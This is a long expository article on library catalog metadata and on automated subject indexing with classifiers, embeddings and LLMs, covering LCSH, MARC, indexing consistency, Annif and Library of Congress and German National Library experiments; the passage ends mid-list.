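# Machine-assigned metadata in libraries and the integrity of knowledge infrastructure

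## What library metadata is and how people depend on it

Library metadata is the structured information that libraries, archives and bibliographic databases keep about the works they hold, such as a work's title, author, subjects and summary. Traditionally, people wrote it. Catalogers did this in libraries, and indexers did it in databases such as MEDLINE, which covers the biomedical literature. Software now writes some of it too, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Most readers never look at metadata for its own sake, but they depend on it whenever they search a library catalog, because the search usually covers the catalog's descriptions of books rather than their full text.

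### One book and its record

Rebecca Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* (2010) is about a tobacco farmer with cancer. Doctors took some of her cancer cells without her knowledge, and the cells became a mainstay of laboratory research. The Library of Congress made the original catalog record for the book, and many other libraries hold copies of that record. The copy at USI Library, at the University of Southern Indiana, includes the parts below. The numbers identify fields in MARC, the format in which most libraries store and exchange records.

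| MARC field | Content | In this record |
|---|---|---|
| 040 | Agencies that made or changed the record | Library of Congress, then ten others |
| 050 | Library of Congress class number | RC265.6.L24 S55 2010 |
| 100 | Author | Skloot, Rebecca, 1972- |
| 245 | Title | The immortal life of Henrietta Lacks |
| 520 | Summary | One paragraph, taken from the publisher's description |
| 600 | Person as subject | Lacks, Henrietta, 1920-1951--Health |
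| 650 | Topic | Seven headings, among them *HeLa cells*, *Medical ethics* and *Cancer--Patients--Virginia--Biography* |

The class number determines where the book is shelved, in this case among works on cancer. A printed copy can be in only one place, but a book can have several subject headings, which are approved terms, or strings of terms, for what a work is about. This book has headings for cancer, cell culture, and the history of African American women. The publisher wrote the summary, so even this record, from one of the world's most careful cataloging agencies, is partly second-hand.

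The seven topical headings come from the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), which contains roughly half a million headings according to *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026). Medical libraries and MEDLINE use the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), and libraries in German-speaking countries share the Integrated Authority File (GND, after its German initials). One record can carry terms from several of these lists. A digit beside field 650 distinguishes them, with 0 for LCSH and 2 for MeSH, according to the field's official definition, the Library of Congress' *650* (2022).

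### What a heading does for a searcher

LCSH, MeSH and the GND are controlled vocabularies, meaning fixed lists of approved terms. Authors choose their own words. If one writes about medical trials on prisoners, another about research abuses, and a third in Japanese, no single search term would find all three books. If catalogers give each book the heading *Human experimentation in medicine*, one search finds them all. A heading can be right for a book that never uses its words. *Toward Piloting Computational Description*, a 2024 presentation from LC Labs, the Library of Congress's experimental unit, gives the example of *New York (N.Y.)--Social life and customs*.

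This works only if everyone uses the same form of a term. Libraries keep that form in an authority file, the official record of approved headings and names. An entry holds the approved form, the variants that should lead a searcher to it, and its links to broader terms. For example, the genre term *Abbreviation dictionaries*, which the Library of Congress (2026) approved in January, has the variant *Abbreviations dictionaries* and the broader term *Dictionaries*. Names work in much the same way. The birth year after Skloot's name would distinguish her from any other Rebecca Skloot. A cataloger or a program can check the authority file to learn whether a proposed term exists, but not whether it fits the book.

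The Lacks book also shows what happens when a heading is missing. ECU Libraries, at East Carolina University, hold a copy of the same record, but theirs has eight MeSH headings and several more from LCSH, including *Racism in medicine--United States--History*. The word "racism" appears nowhere in the Indiana copy, including the title, chapter list, summary and headings. A student who searched the text of the Indiana record for that word would not find the book, and the results page would not show that anything was missing. A wrong heading does similar damage and also brings up the book for people who have no use for it.

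Hider, in *The Search Value Added by Professional Indexing to a Bibliographic Database* (2017), ran 63 real search queries twice on the Australian Education Index, a database of education research, first with the indexers' subject terms and then without them. The searches found 5,256 items with the terms and 3,898 without. The average query lost 27 percent of its results, and nine of the 63 lost half or more. Hider notes that the University of Pittsburgh's library catalog had shown the same average loss. However, nobody checked whether the lost items were relevant, and a persistent searcher might have recovered some of them by trying other words.

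### How catalogers build an LCSH string

Many LCSH headings are strings that a cataloger builds by adding subdivisions to a main heading. The Library of Congress's MARC format has four kinds of subdivision: general (usually a narrower aspect of the topic), geographic, chronological and form. For example, *Cancer--Patients--Virginia--Biography* consists of a main heading followed by general, geographic and form subdivisions. Each addition narrows the subject, as in this series from *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings* (Miller, 2026): *Art, Renaissance*, then *Art, Renaissance--Italy*, then *Art, Renaissance--Italy--Florence*.

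No list contains every valid string, because catalogers assemble many of them as they work, following a manual of about 1,600 pages. Even the order of the parts varies. A guide from Tulane University contrasts *Women--Argentina--Economic conditions* with *Women--Employment--Argentina* and notes that there seem to be no clear criteria for which subdivisions go before the place. Other rules depend on what a heading means. Miller explains that *Art, Early Renaissance--Italy--History* is invalid because *History* can generally follow topical headings but not certain kinds of art heading, and nobody can list all of those. Some decisions are not in the manual. Its lists appear to rule out *Computer crimes--Law and legislation*, but the string was allowed at an editorial meeting on February 17, 2014.

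Cataloging rules also change. On February 2, 2026, the Library of Congress stopped adding form subdivisions and moved that information into separate genre terms, in part to simplify cataloging, according to Librarianship Studies' *Library of Congress to Expand Use of LC Genre/Form Terms (LCGFT)* (2026). A new heading for Skloot's book would presumably end at *Virginia*, with a term for biography in a separate field. Not every library is following the change. In April, a committee of the library consortium CCS (2026) recommended that its members keep form subdivisions as a local practice, partly out of concern for patrons' searches. Catalogs will therefore contain both kinds of heading for years, and a program trained on older records may well keep proposing headings that the Library of Congress no longer creates.

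### How one library's statement spreads

Few libraries describe every book from scratch. In copy cataloging, a library reuses a record that another library has made, often from WorldCat, the shared database run by the library cooperative OCLC. According to LC Labs, one of the last steps in the Library of Congress's e-book workflow is to mark the finished record as ready for distribution to OCLC. Other libraries can then copy the record, so a heading that one person chose in Washington can appear in many catalogs.

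Field 040 of the Lacks record preserves some of this history. The Indiana and East Carolina copies both list the Library of Congress first, followed by the same nine agencies. Indiana's copy then has one more code, while East Carolina's has eleven more, including the code for the National Library of Medicine, which maintains MeSH. The most likely explanation is that Indiana took its copy early and never received the later additions. A third copy, Marmot's *The immortal life of Henrietta Lacks*, has also picked up the German heading *Zellkultur* (cell culture). Mistakes are copied in the same way, and a correction to the shared record may not reach libraries that have already copied it. Field 040 also doesn't show which agency added which heading. Showing that requires metadata provenance, a record of who or what made a statement, when, and by what process. MARC now has a place for this information.

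Tang's data suggest that copying is common. Columbia, Harvard and Princeton had all given LCSH headings to 465,187 of the same books, but the three records came from three different cataloging agencies for only 67,624 of them, about 15 percent. For most of the rest, presumably, at least two of the universities were using the same agency's work.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually test indexing software by comparing its terms with the ones a cataloger gave the same work. Suppose a cataloger assigned Skloot's book four headings: *HeLa cells*, *Medical ethics*, *Cell culture* and *Cancer--Research*. A program proposes five headings, of which the first two match the cataloger's: *HeLa cells*, *Medical ethics*, *Genetics*, *Cancer* and *Racism in medicine--United States--History*.

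Precision is the share of assigned terms that are right, here 2 of 5, or 0.40. Recall is the share of the right terms that the program assigned, 2 of 4, or 0.50. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.50}{0.40 + 0.50} \approx 0.44$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program cannot get a high F1 by proposing very few terms or very many. If it had proposed only *HeLa cells*, its precision would have been 1.00 and its recall 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40.

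The program's three "errors" are quite different. *Genetics* is a loose fit at best. *Cancer* is the cataloger's own main heading without its subdivision, and if the test compared main headings only, F1 would rise to 0.67. East Carolina's record does include the heading *Racism in medicine*. If the cataloger had included it as a fifth term, F1 on exact matches would be 0.60 for the same program output.

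To score many works, researchers either average the results of the individual records (macro-averaging) or pool all the terms and calculate once (micro-averaging). Pooled scores can hide poor performance on the long tail, the many vocabulary terms that each appear on few records. LC Labs found that most subjects in its collection of e-books occurred only once.

### How often catalogers agree

Trained catalogers often choose different terms for the same work. Tonta (1991), in *A Study of Indexing Consistency*, compared the LCSH headings that the Library of Congress and the British Library had given to 82 books on library and information science, a field catalogers can be expected to know. Agreement averaged 16 percent for exact matches and 36 percent when partial matches were included. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing consistency*, found agreement of 24 and 45 percent in two samples of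 documents that two organizations had indexed with the same thesaurus. *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales* reports similar agreement for pictures, ranging from 10.8 to 48.0 percent.

These percentages are lower than F1 scores would be for the same headings because Tonta's measure divides the terms two people share by all the different terms either of them used. In the worked case above, that gives 2 out of 7, or 29 percent, while F1 is 44 percent. Tonta's 16 percent for exact headings converts to an F1 of about 0.28 at most, so a British Library cataloger graded against the Library of Congress, the way a program would be, would have scored no higher than that.

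Much of the disagreement is about detail. In Tang's comparison, the three university libraries gave identical sets of headings to only 39.4 percent of the books, but all three shared at least one main heading for 93.3 percent. *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, an older study of 760 articles that MEDLINE had indexed twice, also found more agreement on central concepts than on peripheral ones. Tang's figures probably overstate independent agreement, because so many of the records were copies. Tang repeated the comparison on the 67,624 books with three separate agencies and reports a drop of only four or five points. But that check starts from a baseline of 81.4 percent rather than 93.3 percent, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

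Some disagreement is inherent in assigning subject headings. The Library of Congress's manual tells catalogers to assign headings for topics that make up at least 20 percent of a work, according to Syracuse University's *Subject Heading*, and two careful people can easily differ on whether racism takes up a fifth of Skloot's book. They may not have read the whole book. In LC Labs' outline, the cataloger works from the introduction or the publisher's summary, then looks at how earlier catalogers treated similar books. A work's creator may also disagree with its headings. For *Typology of creator objections to subject cataloguing of their works*, Bullard interviewed creators of works on Indigenous topics. All 36 interviews contained an objection to the original headings, and half also contained an objection to an alternative set designed to represent Indigenous peoples better.

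One cataloger's headings are therefore only one of several reasonable answers, and a program's low score against them reflects both real mistakes and defensible choices. *The wisdom of the cataloguers* proposes merging the headings from many catalogs, which helps somewhat. Tang's test set offers both a merged answer key and a strict one containing only headings on which every library agreed. The merged key includes any single library's mistakes, while the strict key omits headings like *Racism in medicine* that only some catalogers thought to add, and those can be the ones a searcher needs. A term that is missing from the authority file, or a string that breaks the rules, is still a mistake whichever cataloger supplied the answer key.

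### Why libraries automate

Libraries have more material than their staff can catalog. Proffitt and Dortmund, reporting on a working group of metadata managers convened by OCLC, list backlogs of legal deposits (copies that publishers must by law give to a library), gifts and self-published works, but don't say how large the backlogs are. Until somebody catalogs these works, readers have little chance of finding them. The group thought AI could help by writing brief records that would make the works findable sooner and that people could complete later. It also thought AI could help pick the best of several existing records to copy.

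At the Library of Congress, the pressure comes from a backlog of e-books, which the library now prefers to print books. Its catalogers told LC Labs that subject work takes a great deal of time. They hoped software could suggest headings for experts to review, but doubted that it could produce accurate and complete headings without that review. Managers wanted to shrink the backlog and relieve catalogers of routine steps. Cost is also a motive. Holstrom's *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging* describes libraries' long pursuit of automated indexing as a search for savings.

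Research libraries buy books in dozens or even hundreds of languages, and those in English-speaking countries may have nobody on staff who can catalog a book in Arabic or Chinese. Software that can transliterate a title and suggest subjects appeals most to these libraries, but Proffitt and Dortmund point out that they also lack the language skills to check what it produces. The working group's best idea was to recruit students and faculty who can read the books.

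## How software chooses subject terms

Programs that assign subject terms use four main methods, often in combination. They can look for vocabulary terms in the text, learn from old records which terms go with which texts, ask an LLM for keywords and convert those to approved terms, or find similar books in the catalog and reuse their headings. The result is usually a ranked list with a score for each term, and the library decides where to cut it off. A library that plans to use the terms without review needs a strict cutoff to keep precision high, while one that shows them to a cataloger can afford a longer list with better recall, as Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* Their study compares ten programs on the same German books. (XMLC is extreme multi-label classification, the task of choosing a few labels from a very large set.)

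### Matching words in the text

Lexical matching compares a text, such as a title, an abstract or a whole book, with a vocabulary of approved terms and their variants. The program reduces words to a basic form, so that *cell* and *cells* count as the same word, and then searches the text for every term. It records how often each matched term occurs, where it first appears and how widely it is spread through the text. A small model, which needs only a modest number of cataloged examples, uses these measures to rank the terms.

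This method can suggest any term in the vocabulary, including one that no cataloger ever used. But it misses topics that the author expresses in other words, and it interprets words literally. Given only the title *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, a lexical matcher might well suggest *Immortality*, but it could not suggest *Medical ethics*. More text helps a little. In the German benchmark, lexical matching had an F1 of 0.274 on titles and 0.303 on longer texts.

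The vocabulary and the text also have to be in the same language. In *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen (2025) had to translate the whole GND into English with GPT-4o-mini before they could match its terms to English abstracts.

A newer version of the method compares meanings instead of words. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so *tumor* can match *Cancer*, and with a multilingual model a Chinese phrase can match an English term. Deng and Zhu (2025), in *Exploring the Future of Library Cataloging with AI and Multilingual Embeddings*, combined such embeddings with an LLM in a tool for cataloging Chinese materials. In the German benchmark, matching by embeddings alone was only slightly better than matching words, scoring 0.285 on titles and 0.309 on longer texts.

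### Learning from past records

A classifier is trained on the texts of works and the subject terms catalogers chose for them. It learns which words make each term more or less likely, giving the most weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. Given a new text, it scores each term it has learned. It could learn to propose *Medical ethics* for Skloot's book from words like *consent* and *patient*, even if the book never uses the phrase "medical ethics."

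The simplest design, used by DiSMEC++, one of the programs in the German study, has a separate classifier for every term. This takes a lot of computing when there are hundreds of thousands of terms, so Omikuji arranges similar terms in a tree. It first chooses among large groups of terms and then follows only the most promising branches. XR-Transformer also uses a tree, but it adds a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. The model produces an embedding that takes account of each word's context, and XR-Transformer uses this alongside the word counts.

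Most of these programs treat a subject term as an identification number and ignore its words. A classifier of this kind therefore cannot suggest a term that is missing from its training records, even if the term appears in the text. It also reproduces the habits of the catalogers who made those records, so if they seldom assigned *Racism in medicine*, the classifier will seldom suggest it. The same concern applies to MEDLINE's automatic indexer, which was also trained on past records.

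Classifiers can suggest subject headings indirectly. In a prototype that the Library of Congress (2024) described, a classifier identified the main topics of an e-book and a second step translated them into LCSH. A cataloger then chose from the suggested headings and from broader, narrower and related ones.

### Asking an LLM and mapping its answers

An LLM can name the topics of a text without any training on library records, but its words may not be approved terms. Most systems therefore let the model write keywords freely and then look for the closest terms in the vocabulary. Kluge and Kähler (2025), in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5*, describe a system of this kind from the German National Library. It takes a title and abstract and proceeds in five steps:

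1. *Complete.* Several LLMs write keywords. Each prompt includes 8 to 12 examples of works and their correct terms. The system uses 20 combinations of model and prompt, which Kluge and Kähler selected from 135.
2. *Map.* An embedding model compares each keyword with the vocabulary and replaces it with the most similar approved term.
3. *Summarize.* For each term, the system adds up the similarity scores from all the combinations and divides by their number. A term that many combinations proposed gets a high score.
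4. *Rank.* Another LLM rates the relevance of each term to the work from 0 to 10.
5. *Combine.* The system averages the two scores, giving more weight to the relevance rating:

$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.3 \times s_{\text{ensemble}} + 0.7 \times s_{\text{relevance}}$$

If half of the combinations lead to *Medical ethics*, each with a similarity of 0.9, the ensemble score is 0.45. A relevance rating of 8 out of 10 would then give a final score of about 0.70.

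Mapping can turn a good keyword into a bad subject term. The vocabulary that Kluge and Kähler first used had no names of places, people or organizations. When an LLM correctly wrote the name of a country, the system replaced it with an unrelated term, and requiring a closer match didn't prevent this. They fixed the problem by adding 109,382 names to the vocabulary, so that country names would have a correct match, and then deleting the names from the results.

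Other errors were in the level of detail. The system gave *international law* and *European law* where the cataloger had chosen *law*, and *agriculture* where the cataloger had chosen *agricultural policy*. It did especially poorly with general terms, although catalogers use many of them. It did best with specific terms that the abstract stated or paraphrased.

LCSH makes mapping even harder, because a suitable string may not be in any list. In *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, Chan (2026) reports that LLMs tend to write strings that look plausible but break LCSH rules.

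### Reusing the headings of similar records

In the retrieval method, an embedding model turns the new work and every record in a catalog into lists of numbers, called vectors. The program finds the records whose vectors are most similar to the new work's. It then collects their headings and ranks them, for example by how similar each record is and how many of the records share a heading. This suits LCSH rather well because the program can return a complete string that a cataloger has already built.

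The Library of Congress has done this for its whole catalog. It described the work in an October 2026 post on its blog, *The Signal*, which Downes (2026) summarizes in *AI Sandbox Series*. According to Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026), staff converted about 20.3 million records with Titan Text V2, an Amazon embedding model. They used only the descriptive parts of each record, such as subject headings, class numbers, summaries, tables of contents and notes. Each record became a vector of 1,024 numbers, the largest of the three sizes the model offers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says that larger vectors capture more detail but take longer to compute, and that the model was trained on more than 100 languages.

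The Library has used these vectors to test a subject assistant inside its own cataloging editor. The assistant takes a record without subject headings and returns similar records, whose headings a cataloger can reuse or modify. In another experiment, an LLM generated a "phantom record" for a book that would answer a researcher's question, and the database returned the real records most like it.

Because the Library's assistant searches existing records, it largely avoids inventing subject headings, as an LLM can, but it can still suggest a real heading that is wrong for the book. The Library therefore overstates its case when it argues that using only real records means "there is no risk in generating false or hallucinated subject headings." Suppose a library acquires a biography of another cancer patient from Virginia. The most similar record might be the one for Skloot's book, and the assistant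 would offer *HeLa cells*. *Leave the Judgment to Me* describes a different AI tool that suggested, as a book's primary subject, a topic the cataloger had considered and found not relevant. It also notes that tables of contents and publishers' summaries, which make up much of the text in the Library's vectors, are often inadequate for subject analysis.

Existing headings may also be faulty. Miller built a validator that checks LCSH strings against the Library's rules, using ordinary code for the mechanical rules and an LLM for those that require judgment. To test it, Miller ran 1,000 approved headings from the authority file through the tool, with their approval status hidden. It rejected five, and four of those did break the rules. One was *Military supplies--Japan*, which adds a place to a main heading that isn't supposed to take one. Four in a thousand is a small share, but catalog records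 also contain many strings that were never approved.

Finally, retrieval repeats earlier catalogers' omissions. If they didn't assign *Racism in medicine* to comparable books, the assistant can't suggest that heading, and the first book on a new topic has no good match. Newsroom America gives no figures for how often the assistant's suggestions are right.

### How Annif combines several methods

Because the methods fail in different ways, combining them often works better than using one alone. The best-known tool for doing this in libraries is Annif, an open-source toolkit that the National Library of Finland has developed since 2017. The national libraries of Sweden and Germany have adopted it too. A library loads its own vocabulary and past records into Annif, trains one or more methods on them, and merges the results.

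The version of Annif that Suominen and colleagues built for a 2025 competition combined two classifiers with a lexical matcher. The classifiers were Omikuji, in a configuration called Bonsai, and XTransformer, which uses a pre-trained language model much as XR-Transformer does. Each of the three methods scored the terms it suggested, and Annif took a weighted average of the scores. To set the weights, the team had the software try 200 combinations and keep the one that worked best on a separate set of records. Depending on the language and vocabulary, Omikuji received 47 to 62 percent of the weight, XTransformer 21 to 33 percent, and the lexical matcher 14 to 20 percent.

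The lexical matcher was the weakest of the three on its own, but it could suggest rare terms that hardly appeared in the classifiers' training data. Because its weight is small, a term that only the lexical matcher finds can score at most 0.14 in the English version for the full vocabulary. Such a term may make the list but not rank near the top.

Suominen and colleagues also tried a neural network that learned to adjust the merged scores, for example by lowering those of terms that the methods often suggested wrongly. It did very well on its training records but worse than the simple average on new ones. They got better results by having an LLM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, translate every record so that each existed in both English and German. Annif indexed the two versions separately and added up the scores, which raised average recall from 0.604 for English alone to 0.630. The same LLM wrote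 artificial records for extra training data, but no LLM chose any of the subject terms.

### The LLMs4Subjects competition

The LLMs4Subjects competition ran from October 2024 to January 2025. D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *SemEval-2025 Task 5*. The organizers, at the German national library of science and technology (TIB), wanted to test how well LLMs could assign GND terms to the library's English and German records. They took 123,589 records from the library's open-access catalog, all with abstracts and with terms assigned by its subject specialists. Teams received the titles and abstracts and had to return up to 50 ranked terms for each record. They could work with the full list of about 200,000 subject terms, a smaller list of about 79,000 for the library's core fields, or both. Fourteen teams submitted results.

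The organizers ranked the teams by recall against the library's existing terms, averaged over cutoffs from 5 to 50 suggestions. Although the competition was about LLMs, Annif won on the full vocabulary with 0.63 and picked its terms without one. The German National Library's LLM system came fourth with 0.56. RUC Team's retrieval system, which took its candidate terms from similar records, won on the smaller vocabulary with 0.66. The organizers also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, with a searchable copy of the vocabulary. It sometimes returned badly formed GND codes and ranked below the teams' systems.

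The library's subject specialists then judged the first 20 suggestions for each of 122 records, and the order changed. The German National Library's system came first, with an average recall of 0.51, and Annif came fourth with 0.45. Part of the change has to do with the length of the lists. The LLM system returned about 18 terms per record, so it gained nothing from the cutoffs between 20 and 50. But the reversal also appears when only the first five suggestions count:

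| Answer key | Annif, F1 on first five terms | German National Library's LLM system, F1 on first five terms |
|---|---|---|
| Existing library records | 0.343 | 0.323 |
| Specialists' judgments | 0.363 | 0.412 |

Suominen and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Annif had learned from the library's records and was good at predicting what the library's catalogers would write. The LLMs had seen only a few examples, so they often chose terms that were not in the record but that a specialist would accept. The specialists' answer key included the terms already in the record and every approved suggestion from any team. The specialists judged about half of the LLM system's first five suggestions correct, compared with a quarter when the existing records were the key, although the two figures come from different sets of records.

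The vocabulary may also explain some of Annif's deficit. The specialists judged an Annif run that used the smaller list of terms, while the German National Library had worked with the full one, so Annif may have been unable to suggest some approved terms. The gap between the two systems is uncertain too, because there were only 122 records.

No system's first five suggested terms reached an F1 of 0.35 against the library's records. The scores are low partly because a record with three correct terms can match at most three of five suggestions. Suominen and colleagues also suspect that the library's indexing is inconsistent, because Annif has scored above 0.5 on collections with more consistent records.

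### Why rare terms are hard

A classifier needs examples, and most subject terms have few. The German National Library's benchmark used 951,104 records to train programs on titles, but these averaged only 13.5 records per term, and common terms accounted for a large share of them. For longer texts, it had 167,281 training records, which contained only 67,757 of the 204,056 terms in the vocabulary. Most of the classifiers trained on those records could not have proposed any of the missing terms.

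Rare terms matter because they tend to be specific, and someone looking for literature on a narrow topic needs them most. Yet a program can get a respectable F1 by concentrating on common terms, since these make up so many of the right answers. Kähler and colleagues therefore also calculated a version of F1 that gives rare terms more weight. The weight of a term depends on *n*, the number of training records that have it:

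$$w = 1 + C\,(n + B)^{-A}, \qquad C = (\log N - 1)(B + 1)^{A}$$

Here *N* is the number of training records, and *A* and *B* are constants, usually 0.55 and 1.5. With the 951,104 title records, a term on one record has a weight of about 13.8, and a term on 1,000 records about 1.5.

Suppose a book has one common and one rare correct term, and a program finds only the common one. Ordinary recall is 1 out of 2, or 0.50. Weighted recall is 1.5 out of 15.3, or about 0.10. The penalty for a wrong suggestion is the same whether the term is common or rare.

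### The German National Library's benchmark

Kähler and colleagues used these measures to compare ten programs on German academic books. The GND has about 1.4 million entries, and they used the 204,056 that catalogers had assigned to at least one such book. Of these, 94,362 are topical subject headings, and the rest are names of people, places, organizations, conferences and works. The test set had 4,651 documents, divided evenly among 20 subject groups so that large fields would not dominate the results.

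The programs worked from only a book's title in one task and from the first 30,000 characters of its text in the other. Those characters make up about 6 percent of a book of median length but often include the table of contents. The library's subject experts also rated the first five suggestions from six of the programs, on 500 to 600 documents each. They scored each term from 0 (wrong) to 3 (very useful) for how well it would work as a search query for finding that book. Kähler and colleagues then calculated an F1 score that could give partial credit for terms the catalogers had not assigned.

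The table gives results for seven of the ten programs. A dash means that Kähler and colleagues report no result.

| Program | Method | F1, titles | F1, text | Weighted F1, titles | Weighted F1, text | Expert F1, titles | Expert F1, text | Time per title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-Transformer | Classifier with language model | 0.467 | 0.398 | 0.421 | 0.339 | 0.530 | 0.512 | 10.5 ms |
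| DiSMEC++ | Classifier | 0.426 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.305 | – | – | under 1 ms |
| Omikuji | Classifier | 0.417 | 0.343 | 0.370 | 0.277 | 0.499 | 0.525 | under 1 ms |
| KI-FSPrompt | LLM with similar records as examples | 0.453 | – | 0.436 | – | – | – | 271 ms |
| LLM-Ensemble | Several LLMs, then mapping | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.379 | 0.362 | 0.576 | 0.601 | 998 ms |
| Embedding matching | Compares meanings | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.274 | 0.295 | 0.433 | 0.488 | 9.4 ms |
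| Lexical matching | Compares words | 0.274 | 0.303 | 0.266 | 0.277 | – | – | 23 ms |

XR-Transformer's terms matched the catalogers' most closely on both tasks. The LLM-Ensemble, essentially the system Kluge and Kähler entered in LLMs4Subjects, was well behind on titles. But weighting for rare terms lowered the classifiers' scores considerably and left the LLM-Ensemble's almost unchanged, so the LLM-Ensemble ranked first on the longer texts. On titles, KI-FSPrompt had the best weighted F1. It is a newer program that retrieves similar records and includes them in the LLM's prompt as examples. However, it returns only 3 to 10 terms per book, and XR-Transformer did better on a measure that covers the full range of list lengths.

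The classifiers did worse with more text. They had far fewer training records for that task, and the language models in some of them can process only a short passage. The score of AttentionXML, another classifier in the study, fell from 0.367 on titles to 0.188 on longer text, probably because the opening sentences of an academic book are mostly formalities.

The experts preferred the LLM-Ensemble on both tasks, as the specialists had in LLMs4Subjects. It produced only slightly more "very useful" terms than the other programs. The main difference was that more of its remaining suggestions were at least somewhat useful and fewer were wrong. That helps a cataloger choosing from a list, but the benefit is less clear for a library that adds terms automatically, since "slightly useful" terms would clutter the catalog.

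These ratings may not compare the programs fairly. The experts rated each program on different books so that nobody would see the same book twice, and some books may have been easier. They also completed the official terms for each book after seeing one program's suggestions, which could have biased those terms toward that program. The experts didn't rate DiSMEC++ or KI-FSPrompt, so it's unclear whether they would have liked the newer LLM program even more.

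The LLM-Ensemble was also very slow. At the speeds in the table, it would need about eleven and a half days to process a million titles, compared with about three hours for XR-Transformer and less than 17 minutes for Omikuji. It needed two powerful graphics processors, and longer texts take much more time because it has to process them in pieces. Kähler and colleagues consider it too slow to handle large numbers of works in daily operation.

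The LLM-Ensemble used models that were old by the standards of late 2026 and mostly small. All came out in 2023 or 2024, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The system generated keywords with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, two versions of Mistral 7B, Mixtral-8x7B, OpenHermes-2.5 and Teuken-7B, then ranked the results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kähler and colleagues call their LLM systems snapshots of a changing field. Current models would probably choose better keywords, but they would still need a mapping step, and the largest might cost more to run.

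For now, Kähler and colleagues recommend that libraries build their systems around Annif and combine several methods. The German National Library's automatic indexing already does this, combining classifiers with lexical matching.

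## Errors in machine-assigned subject headings for books

An F1 score measures how closely a program's headings match a cataloger's, but it doesn't identify the mistakes. A cataloger can spot some mistakes in seconds but has to look at the book to find others. Three tests of machine-assigned LCSH recorded the mistakes themselves. LC Labs collected catalogers' comments on headings for e-books. *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging* (Dobreski and Hastings, 2025) and Holstrom's test both sorted free chatbots' errors by type.

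### Kinds of error

Two of the examples below are for Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search engines. The Library of Congress gave it the headings *Google*, *Search engines--Sociological aspects* and *Discrimination*.

| Kind of error | What the program produced | What is wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading does not exist | *Racism in technology*, for Noble's book | LCSH has no such heading | Holstrom |
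| Real heading, different meaning | *Digital divide*, for Noble's book | It means unequal access to technology | Holstrom |
| Too broad | *Biogeochemistry* | The answer was *Sea-water--Iron content* | Dobreski and Hastings |
| Too narrow | *Butterflies--Nomenclature--History* | Nothing in the title suggested a history | Dobreski and Hastings |
| Missing subdivision | *Butterflies*, for the same book | The answer was *Butterflies--Nomenclature* | Dobreski and Hastings |
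| Wrong order | *Television broadcasting--History--20th century--Europe, Eastern* | The place should come before *History* | LC Labs |
| Wrong MARC field | An organization's name in field 650 | Organizations belong in field 610 | LC Labs |

An invented heading keeps a book out of the results for the heading that readers actually use, but it is easy to detect because the authority file doesn't contain it. *Digital divide* is harder to detect as an error in the record for Noble's book, because it is in the authority file and only somebody who knows what the book is about would object to it. If a heading is in the wrong MARC field, library software can fail to recognize a valid name, because it may check topics and organizations against different files.

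The television heading comes from a sample record for Anikó Imre's *TV Socialism*. Its subdivisions may be out of order because software sorted them alphabetically by their MARC codes, which are *x* for general subdivisions, *y* for chronological ones and *z* for places. The usual order is that of Chan's example, *Architecture--Ontario--Toronto--History--20th century*. In the sample record, a period follows *20th century* in the middle of the string, which suggests that those words originally came last. If sorting caused the error, it had nothing to do with the quality of a model's analysis of the book, and a small change to the code would fix it.

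### The Library of Congress experiment, 2022 to 2024

The Library of Congress tested automatic cataloging of e-books in two phases. *Exploring Computational Description*, the Library's summary of the first phase, says that the Library was acquiring hundreds of e-books a day. Between September 2022 and April 2023, a contractor trained and tested five machine learning models on about 23,000 e-books that already had catalog records. The models' output matched those records more than 95 percent of the time for identifiers, authors and titles, but less than 30 percent for genre terms.

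A program only has to find a book's title and ISBN, which are printed in it, but it has to characterize the whole work to assign a genre or subject. *Better Recommendations* (Tang and Jiang, 2025) cites a match of 26 to 35 percent with human catalogers for subject headings, apparently from this first phase.

The second phase, in 2023 and 2024, used LLMs to produce full MARC records. LC Labs tried a little over 30 combinations of prompting software, field descriptions and number of fields requested at once. It also fine-tuned a model, training it further on examples of the task. It used 1,570 records for fine-tuning and 30 for validation, and tested both approaches on a separate set of 400. Most of the reported results come from models by the French company Mistral, largely because these reliably returned output that other software could read, which Llama-2-13b never did. Fine-tuned Mistral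 models had the best results for every field.

A later overview of both phases, also called *Exploring Computational Description*, puts accuracy at around 85 percent for identifiers, authors and titles, and at 50 percent or less for subjects, genres and dates. The decline from 95 to 85 percent does not mean the newer models were worse, because they had to work from entire e-books instead of selected passages, and LC Labs compared their output with complete MARC records instead of simple lists of values.

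The figure for subjects is also hard to interpret, because "accuracy" meant an exact match with the existing record, and catalogers often disagree about subjects. Such disagreement is a much weaker explanation for mismatched dates. The Library concluded that no tool then available was good enough to run without human review.

LC Labs therefore built three prototypes for reviewing the output. The first showed the e-book next to its machine-made record, and the second added the MARC coding for each field. The third ran a vector search on each heading from the LLM and returned the closest approved headings, ranked by similarity. It did the same for authors' names, because a book often doesn't contain enough information to show which of several people with the same name wrote it. The design also called for confidence levels, records of related books, and buttons for accepting or rejecting suggestions.

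Catalogers rated the subject suggestions as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong. They wrote about 250 comments on the ones they had marked wrong, and several complaints came up regularly:

- The subdivisions were in the wrong order.
- The heading needed a place.
- The heading had a place, but the book covered other places too.
- The heading was in the wrong MARC field.
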